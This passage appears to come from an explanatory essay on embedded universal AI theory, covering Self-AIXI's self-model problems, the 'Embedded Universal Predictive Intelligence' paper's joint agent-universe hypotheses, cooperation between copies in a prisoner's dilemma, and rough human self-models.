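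The original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI relied on two assumptions. The first is that the hypotheses in $\zeta$ include Self-AIXI's own way of choosing. The second is that an unusual action does not, on average, greatly widen the gap between its predicted later behaviour and the best possible behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a case where the first assumption holds, but they don't address the second. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the second can fail. On some universal machines, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to choose as well as AIXI.

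An agent could get stuck because its self-model is wrong. For example, say that in each round an agent can stay where it is for 0.1 points or go left, and going left twice earns 1 point. Its self-model gives only a 5% chance that it would go left a second time, so it values a first step left at 0.05 points and stays. If it did go left once, it would go left again, because the second step would earn the point. But it never takes the first step, so it never corrects its self-model. AIXI would plan both steps together.

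*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI take a random action with small probability $\varepsilon$, and adapts a proof that, without such assumptions, the agent then comes within a small margin of the best behaviour. In the example, the agent would eventually step left by chance, go left again on purpose and learn from the result.

However, random actions are dangerous if the world can damage the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an agent can disable itself by exploring and still satisfy a guarantee of this kind, because every way of behaving is equally good once the agent can no longer affect anything. For example, an agent that burnt out its processor on the first day would count as optimal from the second day on.

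Self-AIXI's prior also treats the agent and the world as independent, so the agent learns nothing about the world from discovering that its own program is slow. Its self-model predicts which action the agent will take, but not how much heat the agent will produce while choosing it.

### One model for the agent and the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) replaces these two models with one, as joint AIXI does. Its hypotheses are *universes* that include the agent, so the agent's own actions count as evidence about which universe it is in.

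This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Let $\pi$ be the agent's way of choosing, $\nu$ the environment and $\lambda$ the universe they form together. Roughly, and up to a constant, their similarity is

$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

If the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and the environment is little more than a copy of it, describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits. Describing a universe that uses the same code twice takes little more than 1,000, so the similarity is close to 1,000 bits. The paper proves that such similarities can be arbitrarily large on every universal machine, so no choice of machine makes the agent and its environment independent under the universal prior.

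The similarity can change what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent believes with probability $\alpha$ that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects cooperation half the time. Its expected score is $3\alpha+1.5(1-\alpha)$ if it cooperates and $\alpha+3(1-\alpha)$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $\alpha$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. In standard game theory, defecting is the better choice even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

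The paper shows that reflective oracles work for such agents and introduces a new oracle, which answers queries about a single universal predictor that averages over programs with access to the oracle. Like Solomonoff induction, this predictor leaves out the probability of programs that never answer, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign that probability to some answer. But the new oracle requires all agents to share one prior, and each program must fix in advance how many queries it will make before each bit of output.

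The paper proves that this oracle exists, and that the predictor's forecasts converge to the truth in every universe such a program generates. These universes include ones with several agents that use the predictor, as long as the agents only approximate the best plan. If the agents look further and further ahead and their errors shrink to zero, they approach a state in which each acts almost optimally given its beliefs, and what they observe doesn't contradict those beliefs. All of this assumes that the agents consult the same oracle, which no computer can provide. According to the paper, practical approximations will probably not include their own universe among their hypotheses.

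A further result shows that any deterministic ways of behaving, in any environment, can be an equilibrium of this kind, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, and so never find out that it is wrong. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because the agent may take the fact that it is doing something unusual as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents will behave well.

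This theory can represent more of the Heating Up game than reflective oracles or Self-AIXI can, because its universes can include the agent's computer and its temperature. The action X then brings ten prizes in universes where the agent has the secret stored, and usually none in those where it searched. X is better than the single prize if the agent assigns more than a 10% chance to getting the ten prizes, given that it chooses X. But the agent still compares actions rather than ways of calculating. If its planning overheated the box every time, it would learn to expect nothing after either action, and it could not choose to plan less.

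### Rough self-models

People are also part of the world they predict, and they manage without an oracle or a simulation of their own brains. They know they make more mistakes when tired and can't multiply large numbers in their heads. Wyeth and colleagues note that human computing power is limited, so people's reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere. They suggest reflective oracles as one possible model of how it stops. They find it hard to justify assuming that everyone shares the same oracle, though the assumption is more sensible for a single agent's predictions about itself and the world.

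The human case is good evidence that an agent can do well inside its world despite the size problem. A summary can be enough. In the Heating Up game, the most useful thing for the agent to know about itself is one number, the number of tries it can make without overheating. An engineer could measure it, or the agent could learn it from a few spoiled boxes.

It is weaker evidence that an agent could find the right summary by induction. People didn't learn everything they know about their bodies from their own observations. Evolution gave them pain, fatigue and, as Orseau and Ring mention, protective skulls, after a very long series of bodies without them. In terms of their definition, evolution had already largely chosen the first program.

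Even this inheritance has gaps, since the body has no reliable alarm for a slow loss of oxygen. Pilots who run short of oxygen at high altitude often feel fine while their judgement fails. They can't discover the problem by thinking harder, because the lack of oxygen impairs their thinking. Air forces deal with this by training pilots in low-pressure chambers, where an instructor with an oxygen mask watches them make mistakes they don't notice.
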